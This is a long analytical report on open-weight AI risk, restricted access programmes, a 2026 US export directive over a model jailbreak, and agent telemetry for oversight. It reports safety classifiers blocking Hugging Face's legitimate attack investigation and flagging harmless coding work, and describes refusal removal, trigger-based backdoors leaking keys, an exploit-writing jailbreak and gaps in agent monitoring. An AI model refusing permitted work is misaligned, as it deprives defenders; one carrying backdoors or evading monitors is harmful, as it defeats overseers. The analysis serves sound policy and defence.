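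Hugging Face, one of the signatories, faced this problem as a defender after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers that summer. It tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to reverse-engineer the attack, but their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attempted exploit and blocked it. Hugging Face then turned to a GLM model, which has open weights.

This is a single case, and closed providers could deal with it by relaxing safeguards for vetted defenders. But vetting takes time, and a company under attack has little. If the company already has a capable model on its own machines, it can use that model without anyone's approval.

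### The case against

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter within days. He disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." In November another Anthropic executive, Guillaume Princen, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".

Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation answered that both kinds of model have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. His argument is good for flaws that hurt the person running the model, such as a hidden backdoor, because that person wants the fix. It is much weaker for missing safeguards, because somebody who wants to use a model for ransomware has no reason to install a safer version.

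OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly asked the American government to consider restricting open releases that depend on unauthorised distillation. Such a restriction would be narrower than a ban on open weights, which may explain why OpenAI could also sign the letter. Both companies sell closed models that compete with cheaper open ones, so they have as much commercial interest in the outcome as Nvidia.

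The danger of publishing weights depends partly on the kind of harm. A cyberattack needs little more than a computer, whereas a biological or nuclear weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Critics of Anthropic's position use this difference to argue that a model's answers alone would not bring someone much closer to building such a weapon. The argument is less reassuring about hacking, where open models are also improving fast.

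### Delaying the weights and filtering the data

A developer has the most control before it publishes a model's weights, and a staged release extends that period. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its online service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. During those twelve days, Moonshot could still monitor how people used the model, change the model or cancel the publication.

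Outsiders can also use the period before the weights are released. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 while its weights were still private, and reported that its safeguards did not block offensive work. Moonshot released the weights anyway. A staged release can therefore allow a warning before the weights are public, but it prevents harm only if the developer, or someone with power over the developer, is willing to stop the release. RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has grown overall, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to commercial decisions.

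Filtering happens even earlier, when the developer removes dangerous material from the training data. The model never learns that material, so it has less to reveal when someone strips out its refusals. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's frankness about this unusual for a product launch.

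Moonshot reports that the released model, K3.1 Pro, solved 81% of the problems in an internal test of exploit-writing, while a version without the restrictions solved 90.5%. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, but it still seems much better at hacking than Kimi K3 was in July, if the two ExploitBench scores are even roughly comparable. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so filtering the new data could not remove what K3 had already learned.

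In Moonshot's table, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same internal test, so someone who wants help with exploits can choose another model. Filtering by one developer does little unless its rivals do the same. It also takes skills away from defenders, including any who need to analyse an attack as Hugging Face did.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

The aim of tamper-resistant safeguards is to train a model so that removing its refusals takes a great deal of time and computing power, or damages its other abilities. Ordinary refusal training does neither, as the ten-minute test on Llama showed. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that compressing a model, or training it further for an innocent purpose, can accidentally weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance.

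A tamper-resistant safeguard would have to hold against the most skilled person who tries to remove it, because that person can share the altered copy with everyone else. Resistance to a few known techniques does not prove that a safeguard can do this. AISI believes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk.

### Rules for hosts and distributors

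Most people cannot run the largest open models themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights are about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits. Holding even the compressed version in memory would take about 58 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Nearly everyone who uses such a model has to rent it from a company with a data centre, so that company has the control over its use that the developer gave up.

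Governments could require hosts to monitor requests and close abusive accounts, or require websites that distribute models to take down altered copies. Developers could try to do something similar through their licences. Moonshot's licence already requires any company that sells access to K3.1 Pro and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. The terms Metro Libre describes are commercial, but such agreements could also include safety conditions.

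There is more evidence of the need for such rules than of their effects. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto startup that openly offers a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards, which it launched within weeks of the original model's release. A rule could probably stop a Californian company from advertising such a model, but it would have less effect on a host abroad and none on a criminal group with its own servers.

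Semafor's columnist considers a ban on Chinese open models futile for this reason, and would rather prepare for a world in which anyone can download a powerful model. That may be too pessimistic about hosting rules, which can make misuse less convenient without stopping it completely. But these rules depend on capable models staying too large to run on ordinary computers, and fewer people will need a host as smaller, cheaper models become equally capable.

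### Signing model files

A cryptographic signature lets people check that a model file is the one its developer published. The developer runs the file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the file can recalculate the fingerprint and check it against the signature with the developer's public key. If someone has changed even one weight, the check fails.

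In joint guidance published in October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia advised organisations to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record an open risk if the model has no signature. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises the guidance.

Recent experiments show why testing alone is not enough. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's small Qwen models using a public dataset and a rented processor. When they used the altered model as a coding agent, it leaked a project's passwords and keys when a particular trigger appeared. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor in another experiment by changing about one parameter in 5,000. An organisation could run thousands of ordinary tests on such a model without hitting the trigger.

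An organisation with the original developer's public key could detect either change by checking the signature. This follows from the mathematics, but Microsoft and Nvidia's guidance doesn't show how many organisations check signatures or how many attacks the checks have stopped. A valid signature also doesn't show that the original was safe, because the file would pass even if the developer's own training data contained the backdoor.

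Signing mainly helps honest users avoid bad copies, but it does not protect the public from dishonest users, who may want an altered copy and will not mind that it is unsigned.

### Controlling the harmful act

Controls on harmful acts work regardless of which model a person used. Laws against hacking and limits on who can buy dangerous pathogens or nuclear material apply equally to people using a closed model, an open model or no model. For cyberattacks, the most direct control is to secure the systems that attackers target.

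GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed in every run to take over AISI's hardened network, but the defences failed against the next generation of models. Open-weight models no more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably also fail to take it over, so hardening a network now should still protect against them for a while.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI switched off one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, but still told organisations to revisit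 their risk assessments.

The months before open models catch up are most useful to defenders who can use the best closed models to find their own weaknesses first. A hospital or software company without that access gets the same delay but can't use those models to prepare. Even defenders with access may find that the models refuse to help, as Hugging Face did.

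## Who may use a restricted model, and who decides?

A company that wants to use a restricted model to look for its own weaknesses needs permission, usually from the model's developer. In June 2026, however, the American government intervened, and for two weeks no customer anywhere could use Anthropic's two newest models.

### A service instead of a file

In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use powerful models through a controlled service instead of handing out the software. The developer would have to restrict what people could do with the model and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier if the model runs in the developer's cloud than on the user's own hardware.

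The aim was to keep dangerous abilities from spreading while leaving safe ones available. That is hard in cybersecurity because penetration testers, whom companies pay to try to break into their systems, ask a model much the same questions as criminals would. Every request to a hosted model comes from an account, so the provider can answer the tester and refuse the criminal, but it first has to find out who is behind each account.

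### How OpenAI admits security professionals

Daybreak, also known as Trusted Access for Cyber, is OpenAI's access programme for security work. OpenAI said in November 2026 that approved users get fewer refusals and that some also get models built for cybersecurity.

| Level | Who can apply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with normal refusals |
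| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Fewer refusals on stronger models too, including GPT-6 Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Red with separate model approval | Businesses already in Red | GPT-6 Cyber as well |

Blue is for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to an intrusion. Red adds offensive security testing, including writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and trying to break into a network with its owner's permission.

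Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. OpenAI turns off password sign-in and ordinary email recovery for these accounts, so nobody can sign in with a stolen password. Applicants then verify their identity. Even those who complete every step may not get access, because OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

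Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form, and an identity-checking company called Persona then verifies the business. OpenAI makes its own checks and decides whether the organisation may have Blue, Red or both. Red access requires single sign-on, which means that employees log in through their employer's own system. When somebody leaves, the employer can end their access by closing that one login.

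As a further safeguard, OpenAI by default accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has listed. A thief with a stolen access key would therefore also need to get onto the customer's network.

Even after a customer is approved, Daybreak stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular employees or projects. An employee who uses OpenAI's coding tool through a ChatGPT account must also turn it on before making a request. OpenAI suggests that new customers test their set-up by asking for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. If the permissions are wrong, the model may refuse and offer to write a program that only checks for the flaw.

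Customers may not resell their access, build it into a product or relay other people's requests. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Approval does not include zero data retention, which an organisation has to arrange separately.

### Fable for the public, Mythos for partners

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. It gave access to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models in defensive security work. On 9 June it released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public got Fable, with strong safeguards, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos, with fewer. Mythos's safeguards are relaxed for biology as well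 as hacking, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

Much of the difference between the two lies in safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. If a classifier flags a request to Fable, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected people to find ways past the edges of the filter, so it set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the edge then reaches only harmless material. This setting also means that honest users lose the stronger model for some ordinary work.

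OpenAI does not say on its help pages how many users it has admitted to Daybreak, and Anthropic wrote only of "a small number" of Mythos partners. Without counts of applications and refusals, outsiders cannot tell how selective the programmes are or what kinds of applicant the companies turn away.

### What outside evaluators need

Evaluators want access so that they can check the developer's claims about its model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the scores it gives to possible next tokens. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development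 records.

Deeper access allows more searching tests and gives a thief more to take. Hurel and colleagues therefore drew up a matrix that compares six types of access, from simple queries to model internals and computing infrastructure, with seven kinds of risk:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
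- compromised credentials;
- access that persists when it should have ended.

Each combination of access and risk gets a severity rating, which developers and evaluators can use to choose precautions. An evaluator who only sends prompts does not need the same security as one who handles weights. Some precautions are technical, while others are procedures or contract terms, and the framework assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, a login that expires when the evaluation ends addresses the risk of persistent access with little disruption to the research.

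The ratings are expert judgements rather than counts of incidents, and they came from three workshops in late 2025 and consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project and has an interest in the result, because it decides which evaluators may examine its models. The matrix also leaves out government testers. Still, a common scale would make it easier to notice when a developer refuses an evaluator something that its competitors routinely allow.

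### Export controls on weights

Governments can also decide who gets access, and the American government has tried to do so through export law. That law treats some transfers within the country as exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, the law counts this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States, because the regulations do not count them as foreign persons.

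In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of export-controlled technologies, under the classification number ECCN 4E091. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that the Commerce Department believed no existing model had reached. Exporters would need a licence for every destination, and the department would normally refuse one for countries outside a listed group.

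The control exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful published model, so the threshold for control would rise as developers published more powerful open-weight models. This second exemption fits the idea of marginal risk, but computing power is a poor measure of capability when training methods keep improving. A small, well-trained model could be more capable than a large published one and still be exempt.

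The rule never had much effect. In May 2025, two days before it was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The formal repeal took another 18 months.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. But ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any country or to give any foreigner access, even inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter, which expressly included access inside the country, known as "deemed exports",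 so Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Identity checks like Daybreak's would have allowed a narrower response, but they would have required Anthropic to collect identity documents from every user of a mass-market product.

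Business customers had a similar problem. If a company had built Fable into a sales tool or an automated agent, a foreign contractor could use Fable through it without logging in to Fable itself. The National Law Review (2026) advised companies to trace this indirect access. It also described the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

The department had often written privately to companies that they needed a licence for a particular transaction, mostly sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) called the breadth of this order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national worldwide. The order also broadened what counts as an export. The 2025 rule had controlled weights, but Anthropic's customers never received those,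 and lawyers questioned whether export law covers merely using a model.

### What the government was worried about

Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

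Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It reported that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

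If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but it showed Amazon's report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who agreed that the government had overreacted. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

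The administration's best argument was about trust rather than this one jailbreak. A senior official said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. If a government doubts that a developer will fix problems, it has some reason to act before a worse one appears. But according to the Miami Herald, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. If so, officials changed their minds within days over a finding that Anthropic considered minor.

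### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to what he called "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Axios reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the letter listed these partners in an annex. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A foreign engineer who had been barred because of her nationality two weeks earlier could therefore use the model if she worked for Anthropic or a listed partner.

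OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same day. At the government's request, it offered the model first as a preview to partners whom the administration had approved. OpenAI objected to government approval of users becoming "the long-term default", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

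News reports disagree about a word in Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, quote him as writing that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively deter and address security risks". Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* quotes more of the passage and has "detect" instead of "deter", although it garbles Fable's name. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also gives "detect", based on the account of Reuters, which saw the letter too. "Detect" is therefore more likely to be right.

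The word "detect" matters because a company can deter misuse with stronger refusals alone, but it has to watch what its users do to detect it. Anthropic's other promises also suggest monitoring. It agreed to report malicious activity to the government and to cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

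The government continued to influence access after the controls ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, American and foreign, although a licence was no longer required.

### What has happened since

On 18 June, members of Congress from both parties asked what evidence and criteria the order was based on. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the law sets for controls on emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

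In a 3 August letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators accepted that the government may have had real security concerns but called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked who decides, on what legal authority and by what criteria, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in testing, and how the government would avoid cutting off allies and foreign employees who pose no threat.

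In November, the Commerce Department formally repealed the January 2025 export rules and issued new ones, which are mainly about chips. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already rent large amounts to such companies have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

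These rules, like the June directive, apply to people who use a machine remotely without possessing it. Unlike the directive, they are public and have a numerical threshold, so a company can work out in advance whether they apply to it. However, they do not specify when the government might restrict a developer's model.

### Do defenders get ahead?

Restricted access is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable tools. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly two to seven months, and early access gives defenders more time on top of that. Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before Fable came out, and Fable's safeguards were supposed to limit its hacking capabilities even after release.

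The June directive used up some of this lead. Two weeks without Mythos 5 is nearly a quarter of a two-month lead and about a fifteenth of a seven-month one. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 security and technology professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kachwala's *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* reports that they included security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, who argued that the ban made it harder to prevent attacks.

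The harm is easy to exaggerate, however. If weaker models could find everything in Amazon's report, defenders could keep using them for the same routine work. They lost only what Mythos alone could do. Some critics also overstated how fast rivals were catching up. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* quotes an executive at the security company Cycode as saying that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was reportedly as good as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities. But the British government's tests in July put GLM-5.2 level with closed models at least four months older.

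A head start also helps only to the extent that defenders use it to fix flaws. An organisation can learn about a hundred flaws in a week and take months to repair them. The best measure of Glasswing or Daybreak would be how many serious flaws users fixed because of it, and how long the fixes took.

### Small firms and allies

The organisations with the weakest security may be the least likely to get access. A small clinic rarely has its own security team, so it hires an outside firm. OpenAI bans users from passing on their access, including through security services they sell to others, and directs companies that sell such services to a separate partner programme. The ban is reasonable, since a reseller could give anyone access, but it favours organisations large enough to do their own security work.

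Independent researchers face a similar limit. They can apply for Blue but not for Red, so someone who finds a flaw in her spare time may not get help proving that it is exploitable. OpenAI has allowed a few exceptions. It also says it is working to give Blue users fewer refusals on Astra.

Supporters of restricted access can reply that it also benefits many people without access. If a Glasswing partner uses Mythos to find a flaw in a widely used operating system and the maker issues an update, the clinic is safer as soon as it installs the update. This is a good reply for common software, but it doesn't apply to a program that the clinic's contractor wrote ten years ago, or to a badly configured network.

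Allied countries depend on the same arrangement and have even less say in it. The easing of 26 June applied to American organisations, while foreign Glasswing partners had to wait. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. The five senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models instead. They cited a Chinese developer's share price, which roughly doubled after the June suspension, but this is weak evidence because share prices rise for many reasons. The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence. The company turned to a Chinese model when safeguards on American models blocked its requests for help investigating a break-in, although this means the cause was the safeguards and not the directive.

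### Decisions without reasons

Governments sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing the details of a jailbreak would show people how to use it, and a serious jailbreak might need a response within hours. Neither justifies withholding the details from the developer, who has to fix the problem. The senators allowed for secrecy by inviting the administration to put sensitive answers in a classified annex.

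Clearer criteria would help both sides. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it lets users do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it takes to turn into an attack and how easily others could learn it. By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. A regulator could use the scale to explain a decision without describing the jailbreak technique.

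The companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, so they have a reason to set a high threshold for intervention. An independent body could check the scores, which is one reason evaluators need enough access to reproduce a jailbreak themselves.

Developers' decisions can be just as opaque. OpenAI tells organisations to contact their account team if their eligibility looks wrong, but its onboarding guide describes no formal appeal for rejected applicants.

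### Can vetting stop a dishonest user?

Providers can use identity checks to establish who a user is, but not what that user will do. A security key keeps thieves out of a user's account, but it doesn't stop the account's owner from misusing the model. OpenAI also can't easily check whether a customer has permission to attack a particular network, and a tester with a signed contract sends the model much the same request as one who is lying about having a contract.

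Even a small failure rate lets in more untrustworthy people as a programme grows. If 10,000 people had access and 99.9% of them were trustworthy, ten would not be, and one might be enough to cause serious harm. Checks on companies have a similar weakness, because approving a company also means trusting the people it gives access to.

Vetting still helps, because a criminal who has given a real name and a verified business knows they are easier to trace than someone with a throwaway account. Anthropic claims that distillers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which suggests that ordinary sign-up checks achieve little. Single sign-on and address lists also give outsiders fewer ways in. Most of the remaining risk comes from approved people, and a provider can catch them only by monitoring what they do once they have access. Anthropic requires Fable customers' data to be stored for 30 days,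 partly for this purpose.

### A few gatekeepers

Two companies and one government department made most of the decisions described here, and each has interests beyond safety. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to some of the organisations they vet and compete with others. Amazon, whose report led to the June directive, has its own models and is helping to write the severity scale. Amazon may have acted in good faith, but a reporting system in which rivals can trigger a shutdown needs somebody neutral to check the reports.

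Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and Anthropic was suing over it. Just Security noted speculation that the administration had singled the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against this, because it shows that officials were worried about more than one developer. Yet OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order with a threat of criminal penalties. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treated the companies differently because of the risk or because of its history with Anthropic.

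One reply is that somebody has to decide, and an elected government has a better claim than a company. Anthropic partly agrees. While protesting the June order, it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a law set out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. The senators also want legislation.

Competition offers another check, because a customer rejected by one provider can try another or download an open-weight model. But this helps people who were rejected for good reason as much as those who were rejected unfairly.

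A law could require reasons and appeals for denials without giving everyone access. But all nine of the senators' questions concern the government's decisions, so a statute that answered them all would not give a security firm the right to know why OpenAI had denied it access.

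## What does agent telemetry record, and what does it miss?

Even after approving a user, a provider has to find out what that person's agents do. Providers, and employers whose staff use agents, rely mostly on the records the agents leave. A good record can show which file an agent changed and whose request led to the change. But records may omit most of what happened on the computer, and they often contain private details about people who never used the agent.

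### A bug fix and an email

Suppose Priya, a programmer, asks a coding agent one evening to fix a bug in her company's invoicing software and then email her colleague Tom. A simplified trace, which leaves out some of the model calls, might look like this:

| Step | Follows | Time | Event | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 21:42:07 | Request from user "priya" | "Fix the rounding bug in invoices, then email Tom. I'm at the hospital tomorrow, so he'll have to release it." | Task starts |
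| 2 | 1 | 21:42:08 | Model call | The request and the company's standing instructions | Model asks to read a file |
| 3 | 2 | 21:42:11 | Tool call: read file | invoice.py | 212 lines of code |
| 4 | 3 | 21:42:12 | Model call | Everything so far | Model proposes a change to line 88 |
| 5 | 4 | 21:42:20 | Tool call: edit file | invoice.py, line 88 | Saved |
| 6 | 5 | 21:42:21 | Tool call: run program | run_tests.sh | 48 tests passed |
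| 7 | 6 | 21:43:02 | Tool call: send email | To Tom: "The rounding bug is fixed. Priya is at the hospital tomorrow, so please release it." | Sent |

The user field shows whose account and permissions the agent had. It doesn't prove that Priya typed the request, because someone with her password would leave the same entry. The times put the steps in order and let an investigator compare them with records from other systems. They also show that Priya was working at 9:42 p.m., and a few months of such entries would reveal her usual hours and days off.

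The model calls contain the text the model received at each step. If the agent had done something harmful, an investigator could check whether the instruction came from Priya, the company's standing instructions or text somebody had hidden in a file. The investigator could do this only if the log kept what Priya wrote, including the part about the hospital.

The tool calls and their arguments show what the agent tried to do, and the results show whether it worked. Step 7 shows that the agent emailed Tom and includes the text of the email. Tom never used the agent, but his name and the message are now in its log. The result of step 3 may be a complete copy of the company's code.

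The "Follows" column links the steps, so an investigator can trace the remark about the hospital in the agent's email to Tom back to Priya's request, where she gave it as a reason. Without the column, the investigator would have an edit and an email from the same evening but no proof that they belonged to the same task. The trace can't show whether Priya wanted Tom to know about the hospital.

The company could keep only the times, tool names and links, which would hide the hospital visit from anyone reading the log. But if Priya complained that the agent had disclosed her medical appointment, nobody could use the log to check.

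### OpenTelemetry and the question of content

A company's agent, email service and code store may come from different suppliers, so it helps if they keep records in the same format. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Each entry, called a span, has a start time, an end time and identifiers for itself, the trace it belongs to and, usually, the span that led to it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the model, the number of tokens it processed and the tool it called.

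These conventions leave out the text of prompts, answers and tool arguments unless developers choose to record it. A default log of Priya's task would show that the agent used the email tool at 21:43 but not what it wrote. This omission is good for Priya's privacy, but it makes the log little use to a company that suspects its agent of sending out customer data.

### Recording a change of goal

Wang, Singhal and colleagues, who worked in model risk at the bank Barclays, argued in *MI9* (2025) that ordinary traces miss the events that matter most for oversight. Their schema adds three classes of event to OpenTelemetry's conventions: actions, such as calling a tool; coordination, such as starting a second agent or asking a human for help; and what they call cognitive events, such as setting a goal, making a plan or reading from memory. If Priya's agent decided halfway through to rewrite the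 whole invoicing program, an MI9 log should contain an entry for the new goal before the first unexpected edit.

MI9 then checks the order of events against rules. In one example, a bank requires a manager to approve each transfer. When an agent starts a transfer, the software marks the agent as "pending approval". If a manager's approval doesn't arrive within 60 seconds, the software reports a violation and can restrict the agent. Priya's employer could use the same method to require that tests pass before an agent announces a fix.

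Wang and colleagues claim that log entries that arrive late may cause the system to miss a violation but never to raise a false alarm. Their example seems to contradict this, because an approval logged too late would look like a missing approval.

In tests on 1,033 invented scenarios, about a third of which contained no attack, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations. OpenTelemetry combined with a separate rule checker detected 94.0%, and LangSmith, a commercial tracing product, detected 68.5% with the same checker. MI9 also blocked 58% of attempted violations, while the OpenTelemetry setup blocked 12% and the LangSmith setup blocked 2%.

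These figures are weak evidence about real agents. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and scored the results, so the test involved no working agents. The comparison also favoured MI9, because only MI9 received the events about goals and memory, where Wang and colleagues believe most violations begin.

A real agent may never produce such an event, because many agents only write text and call tools, and nothing in the software marks when a goal changes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some toolkits expose little besides actions. A developer could ask the agent to announce its goals, but the log entry would then be the agent's own description of them.

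### Three places to watch from

Suppose an attacker has altered run_tests.sh, the script in step 6, so that it uploads Priya's private login keys to a stranger's server before running the tests. If someone asks the agent what it did, it will probably answer that it ran the tests and they passed. It may have no information about the upload.

The software around the agent keeps a more reliable record, because it passes on every tool call and can log the exact command and result. But here it would log only one command, run_tests.sh, which finished without an error. The operating system handles everything the script does, so its logs could show an investigator that a program opened the file holding Priya's keys and then connected to an unfamiliar address.

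*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same example, with a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The paper treats the agent's account and the surrounding software's log as a single record, the trajectory, and points out that its smallest unit is one action. In one run, a piece of code made 35 connections to a database of academic papers, but the trajectory showed only a single entry for the code. Some model providers also encrypt the model's reasoning, so customers see a list of actions with no explanation.

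The operating system's records are incomplete too. If the email tool runs on another company's server, Priya's computer only connects to that server, and her operating system doesn't record what the server does next. Its records also don't show why the agent did something. An investigator may need all three sources to establish that the agent sent the email, that Priya had asked for it and that no other program read her keys in the meantime.

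### What AgentSpy found

AgentSpy runs an agent inside an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls made by the agent and every program it starts. System calls are requests that programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. AgentSpy also logs network traffic to match numerical addresses to the names of the hosts the agent contacted.

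Bühler and colleagues use these records in two ways. One is to compare several runs of the same task. For each run, AgentSpy counts the commands the agent ran, the files it read or wrote and the hosts it contacted, and turns the counts into proportions. For any one of these types, the similarity of runs a and b is

similarity = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r))

where r stands for each command, file or host in turn and pₐ(r) is its share of run a's activity of that type. Suppose the agent contacts only the company's code server in one run of Priya's task. In another run, it makes three of its four connections to that server and one to an unknown address. The similarity for hosts is then 0.75 ÷ 1.25, or 0.6. AgentSpy averages the scores for commands, files and hosts, and a low average suggests that somebody should look at what the agent did differently.

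The test used 77 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies written guidance and helper files with each task. OpenAI's Codex software ran each task three times with each of three models: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more alike than a set that included runs of a different task. This was a fairly easy test because the different task was always the one whose guidance differed most from the first task's.

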